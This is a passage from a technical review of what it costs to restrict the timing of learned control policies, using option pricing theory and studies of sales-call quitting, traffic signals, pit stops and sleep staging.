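The plant has $q = 0.1$, $G = 20$ and $D = 50$. If a badly timed purge lost 400 points instead of 40, $D$ would be 410 and the break-even false alarm rate would fall to 0.54%. The window also becomes more attractive if the policy misses early days. If the policy misses a share $f$ of them and purges in hours 4 to 6 instead, its average drops to $12 - 45e - 2f$. When it misses half of them, a false alarm rate of 2.2% is enough to justify the window.

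The window is less attractive without the forced purge. If the code drops a request at hour 2 and the policy never repeats it, the plant earns nothing on every day the policy classifies as early. The average is then $9 - 9e$, and the window raises the average only when $e$ exceeds 1/12, or 8.3%. The window cost is still 2, because a perfect policy would purge in hours 4 to 6 every day. The rest of the loss is remaining error that a deadline would have prevented.

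When mistakes are very rare, the window lowers the average. If $e$ is one in a thousand, the unrestricted policy averages 11.96 points, and the window reduces that by almost 2. Without the window, an accident happens about once every 1,100 shifts, so the plant gives up roughly 2,200 points to avoid each loss of 50. The window is then worth using only if the accident does harm that the points leave out, such as an injury, or if $e$ may be much higher than the designer believes.

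A trial can answer the second question when the break-even rate is high. A policy that misjudges 4.4% of ordinary days has only a 5% chance of getting 66 in a row right, so such a run is fairly strong evidence that the window lowers average performance. With the larger loss of 400 points, the same confidence would require about 550 correct days in a row.

### Options as a model of restricted timing

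Finance has a well-developed theory of what it costs to restrict the timing of an action. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, called the strike. Using this right is called exercising the option. The holder of an American option can exercise it at any time until it expires, the holder of a Bermudan option only on set dates, and the holder of a European option only at the end. Herzberg, in *Continuity corrections for certain perpetual American and Bermudan options on multiple assets*, covers all three with one definition. The value is the best expected payoff, discounted for interest, over all exercise rules that pick a time from a permitted set $J$:

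$$U^J = \sup_{\tau \in J} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r\tau} g(X_\tau)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate, $X_\tau$ is the state of the market at the exercise time $\tau$, and $g$ is the payoff. The holder may choose $\tau$ using only what they know by then. The set $J$ is a hard action window, and the default action is to let the option expire.

These values assume that the holder exercises optimally, so the difference in value between an American option and a Bermudan one on the same terms comes entirely from restricting when the holder can exercise. The model is also simpler than most control problems because the holder acts only once and exercising does not affect the market price.

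A put option, the right to sell a share at a fixed price (the strike), shows how the performance a window gives up depends on which times it removes. Hull's finance textbook has an example small enough to solve by hand, and *Page 8*, a forum thread started by Sankaran, gives the put's value with and without early exercise. The share costs 50 today, and each year its price is multiplied by either 1.2 or 0.8. The strike is 52, interest is 5% a year and the put lasts two years. Pricing uses the probability of a rise at which the share earns the interest rate on average, here $p = (e^{0.05} - 0.8)/0.4 = 0.628$. According to lecture slides by Lyuu (2023), the option's value does not depend on the actual probability of a rise.

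Chen, Du and Qiu (2017), in *Analytic properties of American option prices under a modified Black–Scholes equation*, describe how to value a Bermudan option by working backwards from the last exercise date. On that date, the option is worth its payoff. On each earlier date, it is worth the larger of the payoff from exercising now and the discounted expected value of holding it until the next date.

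1. After two years, the share is at 72, 48 or 32, and the put pays 0, 4 or 20.
2. If the share is at 60 after one year, exercising pays nothing. Waiting is worth $e^{-0.05}(0.628 \times 0 + 0.372 \times 4) = 1.41$.
3. If the share is at 40 after one year, exercising pays 12. Waiting is worth $e^{-0.05}(0.628 \times 4 + 0.372 \times 20) = 9.46$, so the holder should exercise.
4. Today, exercising pays 2. Waiting is worth $e^{-0.05}(0.628 \times 1.41 + 0.372 \times 12) = 5.09$, so the holder should wait.

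If the contract forbids exercise after one year, the 12 in the last step becomes 9.46 and the put is worth 4.19. The table gives the result for several windows.

| Permitted times | Value | Window cost |
|---|---|---|
| Today, year 1, year 2 | 5.09 | 0 |
| Year 1, year 2 | 5.09 | 0 |
| Today, year 2 | 4.19 | 0.90 |
| Year 2 only | 4.19 | 0.90 |
| Year 1 only | 4.24 | 0.85 |
| Today only | 2.00 | 3.09 |

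Removing today as an exercise date doesn't lower the option's value, because a perfect holder would not exercise today anyway. Removing year 1 lowers it by 0.90, or about 18%. Windows with the same number of dates can therefore give up very different amounts of performance.

Removing two dates together can also reduce performance by more than the sum of their separate losses. Removing year 1 loses 0.90 and removing year 2 loses 0.85, but removing both loses 3.09, since each date is a partial substitute for the other. A designer who tests one hour at a time may find that closing each one loses little, then close them all and lose far more than expected.

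With a different payoff, the same restriction can leave the option's value unchanged. A call, the right to buy, on the same share with the same strike is worth 7.14 with or without the early exercise dates. If the share rises to 60 after one year, exercising the call pays 8 and waiting is worth 11.95. If the share falls to 40, exercising pays nothing. Lyuu's slides give the general result that early exercise is never optimal for a call on a share that pays no dividends. By waiting, the holder earns interest on the strike money and avoids a loss if the share later falls. The holder of a put receives the strike money on exercise, so waiting loses interest.

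### The price of waiting

The put's window cost comes entirely from interest. When the share is at 40 after one year, it can only reach 48 or 32 by the end. The put will pay out either way, so waiting only loses a year's interest on the strike, $52(1 - e^{-0.05}) = 2.54$, which is the gap between 12 and 9.46. The share falls in the first year with probability 0.372, so the window's cost today, discounted by one year, is $0.951 \times 0.372 \times 2.54 = 0.90$.

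Ano (2026), in *Multiple Stopping and Exercise Boundaries for American Put Options*, proves the same relation for a price that moves continuously. The setting is the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of a randomly moving share price with constant volatility. At each time $u$ from now, there is a price $b(u)$ at or below which the holder should exercise. If a rule forbids exercise for the first stretch of length $\delta$, the put loses

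$$rK \int_0^{\delta} e^{-ru}\, P\big(X_u \le b(u)\big)\, du,$$

where $K$ is the strike and $X_u$ the share price. The formula adds up the interest on the strike over the time that the price is expected to spend where exercising would have been right. The loss is always positive in this model, but it is tiny if the price is far above the exercise level. It can never exceed $K(1 - e^{-r\delta})$, which for a strike of 52, interest of 5% and a ban of three months is 0.65. If the ban covers the whole life of the put except its last moment, the formula gives the difference between the American and the European value.

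For other tasks, this suggests estimating how much performance an opening time gives up from the loss per minute of delay and how often the system is in a state where acting early would be right. With options, the loss per minute is the interest rate. In a plant, engineers would have to measure it, and it may change during the shift.

Ano's main subject is a put that the holder can exercise several times, with a minimum wait of $\delta$ after each exercise. This combines a minimum dwell time with a closing time, which makes the value drop suddenly. With two exercise rights, the strike of $K = 52$, a wait of three months and a share price of $X = 40$, the holder can exercise for 12 exactly three months before expiry and still use the other right on the last day. A moment later, the holder has time to use only one. Ano proves that the value falls at that instant by at least $Ke^{-r\delta} -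 X$, which is 11.35 here.

The same can happen at a plant. If purges must start at least 90 minutes apart and the window closes at hour 6, two purges fit only if the first starts by hour 4.5. Closing the window just ten minutes earlier could then remove a whole purge on some days.

### How the cost falls as dates are added

A controller that can act only every few seconds is like the holder of a Bermudan option with many exercise dates. Adding exercise dates never lowers an option's value, and under mild conditions the Bermudan value approaches the American one as the gaps between dates shrink to zero. *Total Positivity Properties of American Options* (2026) gives a short proof that takes the best exercise rule for the American option and rounds each exercise time up to the next permitted date. Rounding down would require the holder to know in advance when the signal to exercise will come.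 The rounded rule is allowed for the Bermudan option, so the Bermudan value is at least what this rule earns. As the gaps shrink, the delay from rounding shrinks to zero, and the payoff at the rounded time approaches the payoff at the original time. The proof requires a continuous payoff function and a limit on how extreme payoffs can get on average.

The convergence holds in many models. Herzberg proves it for several assets, with bounded continuous payoffs and prices that do not jump. Chen and colleagues prove it for a model in which prices do jump and large falls are more common than in Black–Scholes. *American options in the Volterra Heston model* (2021) covers a model with very irregular volatility, and *Optimal Stopping via Distribution Regression* (2023) covers every process with continuous paths, including those in which the future depends on the whole past. But to judge whether one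 decision per minute is enough, a designer also needs to know how fast the convergence is, which *Optimal Stopping via Distribution Regression* leaves for future work.

Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *On the convergence from discrete to continuous time*, determine the speed of convergence for a narrower class of problems. A single price moves continuously, the option never expires, and the best rule is to exercise when the price first reaches a threshold $x_*$. The payoff must be smooth near the threshold, and the value function must join the payoff there without a kink. If the holder can exercise only at times $0, h, 2h, \ldots$, the loss in value shrinks in proportion to $h$. The best threshold shifts in proportion to $\sqrt{h}$, which is much larger than $h$ when $h$ is small.

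They also give the coefficients. Suppose that the option is a right to start a project at a fixed cost $k$, and that the project's value $S$ has constant volatility $\sigma$ and no trend. The best threshold with continuous exercise is $x_* = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}k$, where $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} + 2r/\sigma^2}$. Their formulas then reduce to

$$\frac{V - V^h}{V} \approx 0.25\, r h, \qquad x_*^h \approx x_*\,(1 - 0.58\,\sigma\sqrt{h}).$$

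At 5% interest and 20% volatility a year, the holder of the unrestricted option should wait until the project is worth 1.86 times its cost. If the holder can decide only once a month, the threshold falls to 1.80 times the cost, because holding out for a slightly better price means waiting a whole month. The option loses only about 0.1% of its value.

Results may differ in other settings. For a put with an expiry date in a model with discretised prices, *Error bounds and convergence for American put option pricing* derives an error bound that halves each time the time between exercise dates halves. Ano's convergence proof for several exercise rights uses estimates that shrink only with $\sqrt{h}$. Both are upper limits, so the true error may be smaller. Herzberg finds that in many common models no polynomial in $h$ describes the gap for a put without an expiry date, but this assumes that the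 exercise region does not depend on $h$, whereas it does in the problems that Dupuis and Wang study.

A long blocked period can still lose a lot of performance. A fine grid of dates leaves only short gaps, whereas a hard action window removes one long stretch, and adding decision times inside the window does not recover the blocked hours. The rounding argument still limits the loss from an opening time. If every action that the perfect policy would take before the window opens is postponed until it opens, the resulting policy obeys the window, so the loss from the window is at most the average loss from postponing. In the purge example, postponing from hour 2 to hour 4 loses 20 points on 10% of days, an average of 2 points, which is the full loss from the window. A closing time has no such simple limit, because a policy that has to act earlier lacks the information it would have gained by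 waiting.

### Restrictions that reduce learning error

Besides removing error by blocking bad actions, a restriction on timing can make the task easier to learn. Metelli and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated control problems with different values of $k$, the number of steps for which each action is repeated. All the training data came from the unrestricted system. Their restriction applies to every action and allows a new choice only at fixed intervals, so it is closer to a minimum dwell time than to a window around one dangerous action.

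Making actions last longer cannot improve the best possible policy, but it often improved the learned ones. In Cartpole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the average return was 169.9 with a new choice at every step, 239.5 with one every four steps and 10.0 with one every eight. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the average return improved from −111.1 with a choice at every step to −92.4 with one every 32 steps, then fell to −136.7 with one every 64. On all eight problems, the average return was highest when the policy could not choose a new action at every step, although the improvement on one of them, a swinging pendulum, was within the noise.

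The researchers give two reasons why fewer decisions can help. First, the effects of different actions are easier to tell apart in the data when each action lasts longer than a fraction of a second. Second, errors in the estimated values accumulate over fewer decisions. Their bound on the learning error contains the factor $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma^k)$, which falls from 99 at $k = 1$ to about 24 at $k = 4$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The rest of the bound may also change with $k$, so this comparison is rough.

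They also bound how much performance the restriction can lose. The bound depends on how quickly the state changes and on whether the policy takes similar actions in similar states, because the controller keeps applying an old action to a new state. If the state can change abruptly, the bound may be useless even at $k = 2$. This fits the sudden collapse in Cartpole, where a pole that falls for eight steps may be impossible to rebalance.

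How much performance a restriction gives up depends on how the policy was trained. In *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026), two policies learned a balancing task from data recorded at long intervals, and both failed when they acted at those intervals. When acting every 0.02 seconds, one of them kept its balance for the full ten seconds in every test, without retraining. The other, trained by ordinary Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the value of each action), still fell after about 1.3 seconds on average. Restricting the controller to the long intervals would therefore make the first policy fail but hardly matter for the second, which falls either way.

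*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) reports a similar difference after retraining. When the researchers cut decisions from about 31 to 8 per second, one kind of controller kept most of its performance and the others lost more. The learning benefit of infrequent decisions may also shrink as algorithms improve. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) looks for conditions under which learning guarantees stay equally strong as decisions become more frequent. If a learner meets such conditions, making it decide less often would still reduce its performance but would do little to help it learn.

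### Choosing the edges of a window

Designers usually start placing a window from logged decisions, which record when the action happened, in what state, and with what result. Averaging the results and counting how often the action did damage at each hour can be badly misleading. Suppose experienced operators have purged at hour 2 only on early days. Purges in the log then average 30 points at hour 2 and 10 points at hours 4 to 6, so hour 2 looks like the best time to purge. The log doesn't include the loss of 40 points from purging at hour 2 on an ordinary day, because no operator did that. Evidence of that loss has to come from past mistakes, controlled trials or a physical model of the plant.

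The useful comparison is between acting now and acting at the nearest permitted time on the same day. In the example, a correct request at hour 2 gains 20 points compared with a purge in hours 4 to 6, and a wrong one loses 50. If a share $p$ of the requests at hour 2 are correct, opening that hour helps when

$$20p > 50(1-p),$$

which means that $p$ must be above 5/7, or about 71%. This is the same condition as $e < 2/45$, but it may be easier to check. The learned policy can run alongside the existing controller and record its requests without carrying them out, and engineers can establish afterwards which days really were early.

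Comparing average results directly takes more data. At the break-even error rate, the unrestricted policy's daily result has a standard deviation of about 12 points, because most days score 10 and a few score 30 or −40. Estimating its average to within one point, with 95% confidence, would take about 540 shifts.

The performance lost to a window is not the sum of the losses from its separate hours, so the designer should test each candidate window as a whole. The designer should then retest the chosen window on data that wasn't used to choose it. If 20 candidates are equally good and each estimate has an independent error of about one point, the best-looking one will on average appear almost 1.9 points better than it is. In the purge example, that would hide nearly all of the performance lost to the window.

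Herrera, Krach and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Stopping via Randomized Neural Networks*, use such a split when they train a neural network to decide when to exercise an option. The network learns its exercise rule from half of the simulated price paths, and they estimate the rule's value on the other half. If they used the same paths for both, the network could memorise how particular paths continue and seem to predict the future. For a plant, it is safer to choose the window on earlier months and test it on later ones than to split the days at random, because neighbouring days resemble each other and a random split would put them on both sides.

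Metelli and colleagues had to choose $k$ without further access to the system, which is often the situation of a designer with only a log. They did not simply pick the value with the highest predicted return, because the prediction may be wrong. For each candidate they calculated

$$B_k = \hat{J}_k - \frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}\,\big\lVert \tilde{Q}_k - Q_k \big\rVert,$$

where $\hat{J}_k$ is the predicted return, $Q_k$ the learned estimate of action values and $\tilde{Q}_k$ the estimate after further learning updates. A large difference between the two means that the estimate has not settled, and the candidate loses points for it. In Cartpole the method always found the best $k$. In the other problems its choice fell short of the best by 0.8 to 5.3 points of return on average, for example by 5.3 in a hopping task where the best return was 73.4. The method assumes that the logged states resemble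 those that the new policy will visit, and a window can break this assumption by moving actions to hours when they used to be rare.

If the log contains 30 purges at hour 3 and none caused damage, the true rate of damage could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 purges without damage. When an hour has too few records, the designer can combine it with neighbouring hours if there is a physical reason to expect similar results, or keep it closed until there is more evidence. If the possible damage is large, keeping the hour closed is the better default, because the designer can at least estimate the performance lost.

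However, once the window forbids purges at hour 3, engineers can no longer learn from the log whether purges at that hour have become safe, so an overcautious window can stay in place indefinitely. Occasional supervised purges, on days when a bad result would do little harm, can provide the missing records. Engineers can also use requests blocked by the code to check whether the policy was right about the state of the plant.

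The break-even error rate can change even if the dangerous hours stay the same. If early days became twice as common, 20% instead of 10%, the average loss from the window would double to 4 points per shift and the break-even rate would rise from 4.4% to 10%. If early days fell to 5%, the break-even rate would drop to 2.1%. Retraining also changes the policy's error rate, so a window that was worth keeping with the old policy may not be with the new one. Each review should therefore re-estimate the share of early days and the policy's current error rate, even when the hourly records look the same as before.

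## What happened when learned policies were held to fixed times?

A designer judging a time window needs measurements of its drawbacks and of what it prevents. Four studies from 2025 and 2026, on sales calls, traffic signals, Formula 1 pit stops and sleep monitoring, provide some, but they cover average performance much more than rare losses. The traffic and sleep studies compare the same learned system with and without a timing rule, so they test a window almost directly. The sales study varies the times at which a program may end a call, but retrains the program for each set of times. The pit-stop study doesn't test a window, but one of its simulations shows how much a driver can lose by missing the right lap.

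### Abandoning sales calls

*Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) analyses 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications firm offered electricity contracts to its mobile customers. Only 5.5% led to a sale. Failed calls were shorter than successful ones, averaging 169 seconds against 630, but there were so many of them that they took up 82% of the total time.

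The researchers trained GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to read a call's transcript and decide whether to end the call. The model never speaks to the customer. A program runs the model only at set times, so it cannot end a call at any other time.

To create the training examples, the researchers calculated which quitting time would have earned the highest reward for each recorded call. A sale adds 1 to the reward, and each second on the phone subtracts about 0.00028, the average number of sales per second of calling. Under this reward, it is best to end a failing call at the first permitted time and to let every successful call run, because the deduction for even the longest successful call, at 52 minutes, was less than 1. The model then learned to predict the best decision from the transcript so far.

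The model was tested on 2,438 calls not used in training, 132 of which ended in sales. When it could end calls only at 60 or 90 seconds, it kept 128 of the sales and saved 46 of the 128 hours of call time. If salespeople spent the saved hours on new calls with the usual success rate, they would make another 47 sales, bringing the expected total to 175, a 33% increase. The paper's introduction gives 130 kept sales, but only the 128 in its results fits this total.

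The researchers then added a decision at 30 seconds and retrained the model. This version saved 69 hours and raised expected sales by 37%, but it kept only about 110 of the original sales. The abstract reports the larger time saving and says the agent preserved nearly all sales, but the claim about sales is true only of the version without the 30-second decision.

Manzoor and colleagues repeated the comparison with two much smaller models. They also ran the GPT-4.1 versions, without retraining, on 8,334 calls from a campaign six months later. That campaign offered a similar contract to customers of a cheaper brand, and only 31 of its 153 salespeople had worked on the first one.

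| Model and calls | Sales without the model | Kept, quitting at 60 and 90 s | Kept, quitting also at 30 s | Rise in expected sales, 60 and 90 s | Rise in expected sales, also 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 132 | 128 | about 110 | 33% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 132 | 115 | 86 | 9% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 132 | 103 | 81 | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1, later campaign | 405 | 328 | 275 | 10% | 16% |

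In every row, allowing a decision at 30 seconds raises expected sales but loses more of the sales that salespeople actually made. Disallowing it gives up 3–6% of expected sales and saves 13–22% of the actual ones. The researchers trained a separate version of the policy for each set of times, so the difference in expected sales is a reasonable estimate of how much the window reduces them, although it also includes each version's learning error.

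The ranking depends on how many sales the firm can make in the saved time. With GPT-4.1, the 30-second decision loses 18 more sales but saves 23 more hours, in which the firm could make about 23 sales at its usual rate. The advantage would disappear if a freed hour produced 23% fewer sales than usual, for example because the firm was running out of customers to call. In the other rows, the drop needed to erase the advantage is between 23% and 32%.

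By a rough calculation, ending a call at 30 seconds instead of 60 is worthwhile only when about 99% of the calls ended would have failed, assuming the model would otherwise decide correctly at 60 seconds. Ending a failing call early saves half a minute, worth about 0.0085 sales. Ending a call that would have succeeded loses about 0.83 sales, after allowing for the ten minutes it would still have taken. Calls picked at random would fail 94.5% of the time, so the useful range of accuracy is narrow.

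Waiting also gives the model better evidence. At 30 seconds, its decisions to quit were associated with phrases such as "who?" and "tell me", which suggest that the salesperson has not reached the right person. By 60 seconds, they depended more on signs of interest or disinterest. A separate predictor that read only the first minute rated 60% of the test calls as the riskiest, and none of those calls led to a sale.

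#### A deadline that ignores the conversation

The researchers also tried ending every call that had not produced a sale by a fixed time, whatever the customer had said. At every cut-off, this gave fewer expected sales than the language model did, and fewer than the salespeople achieved on their own.

The lengths of the calls explain why. The shortest successful call lasted 79 seconds, so a 60-second deadline would have lost every sale. A deadline late enough to spare most successful calls saves little time, because most failing calls have already ended by then. A deadline also forces the policy to hang up, which is the harmful action in this task. The protective rule is to forbid hanging up before a set time, with staying on the line as the default action.

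The result depends on the method as well as the permitted times. With the same three decision times, the language model increased expected sales by 37%, while a reinforcement learning method designed for stopping problems changed them by between −9% and +4%, depending on the size of its network. Many of the reinforcement learning runs failed outright in training.

These results come from recorded calls at one firm, and the model never ended a live call. The recordings include no call shorter than 60 seconds, so the 30-second results apply only to calls that lasted at least a minute. No version of the model could end a call at any moment, so it is unknown how much performance is lost in total by restricting the times.

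### Traffic policies under unfamiliar timing rules

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measure how traffic-signal policies perform when conditions differ from those in training. They train each policy in one simulator and run it in a second, which stands in for the real world. In one group of tests, the policy can switch to any phase at any decision during training, but the second simulator enforces the rules of US signal plans. If the policy requests a forbidden change, the controller drops the request and keeps the current phase.

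The mildest setting enforces only minimum and maximum green times. This is nearly a direct test of a hard action window, since the same policy runs in the same simulator with and without the rule. The table gives average travel times in seconds for two learned controllers, DQN (a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network) and PressLight (designed to coordinate signals along a main road). The last column shows a simple controller that gives each phase 30 seconds in turn.

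| Network | DQN, no rule | DQN, with rule | PressLight, no rule | PressLight, with rule | Fixed 30 s phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 1 signal | 151 | 159 | 159 | 166 | 198 |
| Bullhead City, 1 signal | 127 | 132 | 129 | 133 | 183 |
| Tempe, 16 signals | 82 | 87 | 92 | 91 | 132 |
| Bullhead City, 3 signals | 145 | 183 | 147 | 275 | 195 |

On the first three networks, the rule adds at most 8 seconds, or 6%. On the fourth, it adds 38 seconds for DQN and 128 for PressLight, which then does worse than the fixed phases. Al Rafi and colleagues report mostly larger losses because they compare the second simulator with the first, and the two differ by 6 to 19 seconds on these networks even without any rule. For example, they report a loss of 16 seconds for DQN at the single Tempe signal, but half of it comes from the change of simulator rather than from green times.

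The small increases are surprising given how often the controller blocked requests. DQN made 179 forbidden requests in an hour at the single Tempe signal and 143 at the one in Bullhead City. If DQN decides every ten seconds, as in the benchmark's tests of delayed signals, the controller blocked 40–50% of its decisions. Many of the blocked changes probably happened a few seconds later, once the minimum green had passed, and a short delay to a phase change does little harm.

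The large losses on the three-signal network occurred mostly because the policy had not been trained with the rule. After further training that took such rules into account, DQN averaged about 148 seconds there, close to the 145 seconds without them.

#### Stricter rules

Real signal plans also restrict the order of the phases. The strictest setting, which permits only one successor to each phase, added 37 to 53 seconds to the average trip for both controllers on all four networks.

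Three intermediate settings forbid about 43% of phase changes, and their average travel times ranged from 146 to 1,877 seconds. In the worst case, DQN at the single Bullhead City signal let 199 vehicles through in an hour, compared with 1,370 when only the green times applied.

These rules depend on the current phase, not the clock, so they are not time windows. But the failure shows a danger in any rule that drops requests and holds the current setting. DQN made 237 forbidden requests in that hour, and the maximum-green timer forced 117 phase changes, about one every 31 seconds, so the timer was making almost all the changes. It forced nearly as many under the strictest rule, 99, yet the average trip there took only 178 seconds. This is probably because the strictest rule's fixed order gives every phase a turn, whereas forced changes under the intermediate rules can repeatedly skip the traffic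 that needs a green light.

#### Why masking does not prevent forced changes

Al Rafi and colleagues also tested an action mask, which selects the permitted phase that the policy ranks highest. The mask eliminates forbidden requests by construction, but forced changes remain. Keeping the current green is permitted until the maximum-green timer expires, so a policy that ranks this phase highest can request it at every decision until the controller changes the phase itself.

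The table shows both counts for DQN after further training on randomly varied rules. Each cell gives forbidden requests per hour, then forced changes.

| Network | Green times only, no mask | Green times only, mask | Fixed phase order, no mask | Fixed phase order, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 1 signal | 181 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 220 / 91 | 0 / 9 |
| Bullhead City, 1 signal | 213 / 1 | 0 / 4 | 233 / 94 | 0 / 31 |
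| Tempe, 16 signals | 1,861 / 318 | 0 / 328 | 2,664 / 1,043 | 0 / 592 |
| Bullhead City, 3 signals | 318 / 108 | 0 / 97 | 607 / 235 | 0 / 133 |

When only green times are enforced, the mask hardly affects travel times or the number of forced changes. In 11 of 12 comparisons for DQN, travel times differed by about a second or less. Until the minimum green has passed, only the current phase is permitted, so the mask selects the phase the controller would have kept anyway.

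With a fixed phase order, a mask that limits the policy to the current phase and the permitted next one reduced changes forced by the timer by 43–90%. Without the mask, a policy that selects the wrong phase keeps the current green until the timer expires. The mask rules out those selections, so the policy can often move on before the limit. The mask shortened the average trip by 7 to 19 seconds in every comparison, for both controllers.

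Masking can also make a policy perform much worse. Under one of the intermediate rules on the three-signal network, it raised the published loss of a retrained PressLight policy from 32 to 448 seconds. When masking blocks the policy's first choice, the second may be poor, particularly if the policy had little experience in training of what follows it.

A designer could also remove the forced changes by making the mask forbid the current phase at the last decision before the limit. The light would still have to change, but the policy would choose the next phase. With a decision every ten seconds, this could end a green up to ten seconds early.

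Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the simulations contain no pedestrians. More importantly, minimum green times exist largely to prevent rear-end crashes, but the benchmark measures how much travel time they add and does not report crashes or near misses for these tests.

### Pit stops and a plan that changes every lap

A Formula 1 driver loses time by stopping for new tyres but laps faster afterwards, so the team has to choose when to stop. The best lap can change suddenly if an accident brings out the safety car, because all cars slow down and stopping loses the driver only about 60–70% as much time as usual. In *AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy*, Méndez and Thraves (2026) built a simulator from race data and used it to compare learned policies with a mathematically optimised plan.

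The plan minimises the driver's remaining race time, given the wear on each type of tyre. It ignores rivals and assumes no future interruptions. The program solves the problem again on every lap using the current state of the track, so the plan is not a fixed timetable. It can take advantage of a safety car that is already out, but it cannot delay a stop in case one appears. A schedule fixed before the start could do neither, so the study does not show how learned timing compares with fixed times.

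The researchers trained policies with five reinforcement learning algorithms for eight circuits of the 2024 season. On every lap, the policy either stayed out or stopped for one of three types of tyre. Each policy ran 500 simulated races per circuit in two settings. The simulator generated the rivals' stops and the interruptions in one setting and copied them from the actual race in the other.

Only two of the five algorithms beat the plan with both generated and real events. PPO, which improves a policy in small steps, finished on average 0.33 positions ahead of the plan with generated events and 0.49 ahead with the real ones. A version of PPO with a memory of earlier laps beat the plan by smaller margins. A2C was 0.44 positions ahead with the real events but behind with generated ones. The other two algorithms were behind in both settings.

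The algorithms could plan a race. Without rivals or interruptions, the best training runs of four algorithms came within about 1.5 seconds of the optimal race time on average. Their rankings changed once the simulator added competition and chance. Replacing a fixed rule with learned timing may therefore improve or worsen results, depending on the algorithm and the test conditions.

With the real events, PPO also finished 0.66 positions ahead of a simulated replay of the drivers' own pit stops. The replay is a fairer comparison than the official results because the simulator placed the drivers an average of 0.94 positions higher than they really finished. At the Belgian Grand Prix, the drivers' actual strategy beat every algorithm and the plan.

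#### Penalties for bad times, and one costly lap

The learned policies had no hard time window, but in training a stop in the first five laps reduced their reward by 100 and one on the final lap reduced it by 150. A single finishing position was worth 150, and each championship point another 300, so a policy that expected to gain one position from an early stop would still choose it, whereas a hard window would rule it out. Hard limits did apply to the simulated rivals, which could not stop in the first five laps or, unless the race was under caution, in the last seven.

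A badly placed window could lose points by blocking a well-timed pit stop. In one simulation of the Saudi Arabian Grand Prix, the safety car comes out on lap 7 while the PPO policy is in sixth place. Méndez and Thraves simulated the rest of the race 500 times for each possible action on that lap, with PPO making all later decisions. Stopping for medium tyres earned 12.1 championship points on average, and staying out earned 2.2 fewer (about 18%).

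An opening time of lap 8 would have had this effect. The simulator allows stops under the safety car only on its first lap, so a driver who misses that lap cannot save time by stopping on the next one. In about 70% of the simulated continuations, PPO postponed its stop to the second half of the race. At a traffic signal, the policy can usually make up for a blocked request a few seconds later, but here the opportunity was gone. The loss would be smaller on an ordinary lap, and it might be very small if the window closed a few laps before the finish.

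The study provides no evidence that learned timing reduces bad results. Final positions were about equally spread out for all the methods, including those with better averages.

### A lock on switching during sleep

Some experimental devices stimulate the nervous system during sleep and use a different stimulation policy for each sleep stage. A trained classifier identifies the stage from each 30-second segment of EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. During a long stretch of light sleep, the classifier may label a few uncertain segments as waking, and the device would change its stimulation each time the label changed.

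Gao (2026), in *Duration-Aware World Models for Sleep Staging with Dwell-Time Constraints*, simulates a lock that enforces a strict minimum dwell time in each sleep stage. Once the scheduler has accepted a stage, it ignores other labels until the minimum has passed. The minimum is one minute for waking and for the lightest sleep, three minutes for the next-lightest, and two minutes each for deep sleep and REM sleep. The same classifier output is used with and without the lock, which allows a direct comparison.

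| Method, over 32 nights | Switches per night | Stages shorter than the minimum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier labels alone | 306 | 71.8% | 0.734 |
| Statistical smoothing | 65.6 | 11.3% | 0.771 |
| Lock | 41.3 | 0% | 0.687 |

The lock removed 87% of the switches, and every stimulation policy ran for at least 90 seconds. Accuracy, the share of segments with the correct label, fell by 4.7 percentage points. In an eight-hour night of 960 segments, that means about 45 more mislabeled segments, or 23 minutes.

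Smoothing appears more accurate and removes most of the switches, but it does not guarantee a minimum duration. Smoothing may also have an unfair advantage in this comparison, because its algorithm normally chooses the most likely sequence of stages for a whole recording and so can use later segments to correct earlier ones. A device that must act during the night does not yet have those later segments.

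In another of Gao's tests, a simple rule used the complete recording to merge short stages into neighbouring ones. Only 0.1% of stages remained below the same minimum durations, and accuracy rose slightly, to 0.737. The minimums therefore need not reduce accuracy. Most of the loss seems to come from committing to a stage in real time, before the following segments show whether the label was right.

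Accuracy counts every wrong segment equally, but the pattern of errors may matter more for a patient. The lock replaces many brief mistakes with fewer, longer ones. For example, if the scheduler wrongly accepts the three-minute stage, the device keeps the wrong stimulation for at least three minutes. Whether this is better than several brief changes depends on the treatment, and could not be tested in the simulation because it involved no stimulation.

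The lock also lacks the stability guarantee that Nakamura and colleagues proved for switching controllers. Their minimum time depends on how far each controller can push the system off target and how fast the system recovers. Gao's minimums are instead based on the expected length of sleep stages, and nobody has measured how quickly a sleeper's response to each stimulation policy settles.

### Average performance and rare losses

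The four cases suggest that a mild timing rule often reduces average performance by only a few per cent. The loss was large when waiting did lasting harm, as with the missed stop in Saudi Arabia, or when the policy kept choosing actions the rule blocked while queues grew. An average over several sites can hide such losses, since the same green-time rule barely worsened PressLight's travel times on three networks but nearly doubled them on the fourth.

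The evidence on rare losses is much weaker, because none of the studies measures how often a window prevents a very large loss. The sales study comes closest. A later opening time stopped the model from ending some calls that would have led to a sale, which is the kind of mistake a window should prevent. But each mistake lost only one sale, and these mistakes were common enough to count in a sample of a few thousand calls. The average already fully includes such losses, so the result is little evidence about mistakes that are far rarer and more damaging.

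The samples are also too small to find such mistakes. A disaster that happens in one race in 1,000 would not appear in 500 simulated races about 61% of the time. The sleep test covers 32 nights, and each traffic result for an unmodified policy comes from one simulated hour. A direct test would take a policy known to make a serious mistake, run it on the same cases with and without the window, and count the large losses in each.

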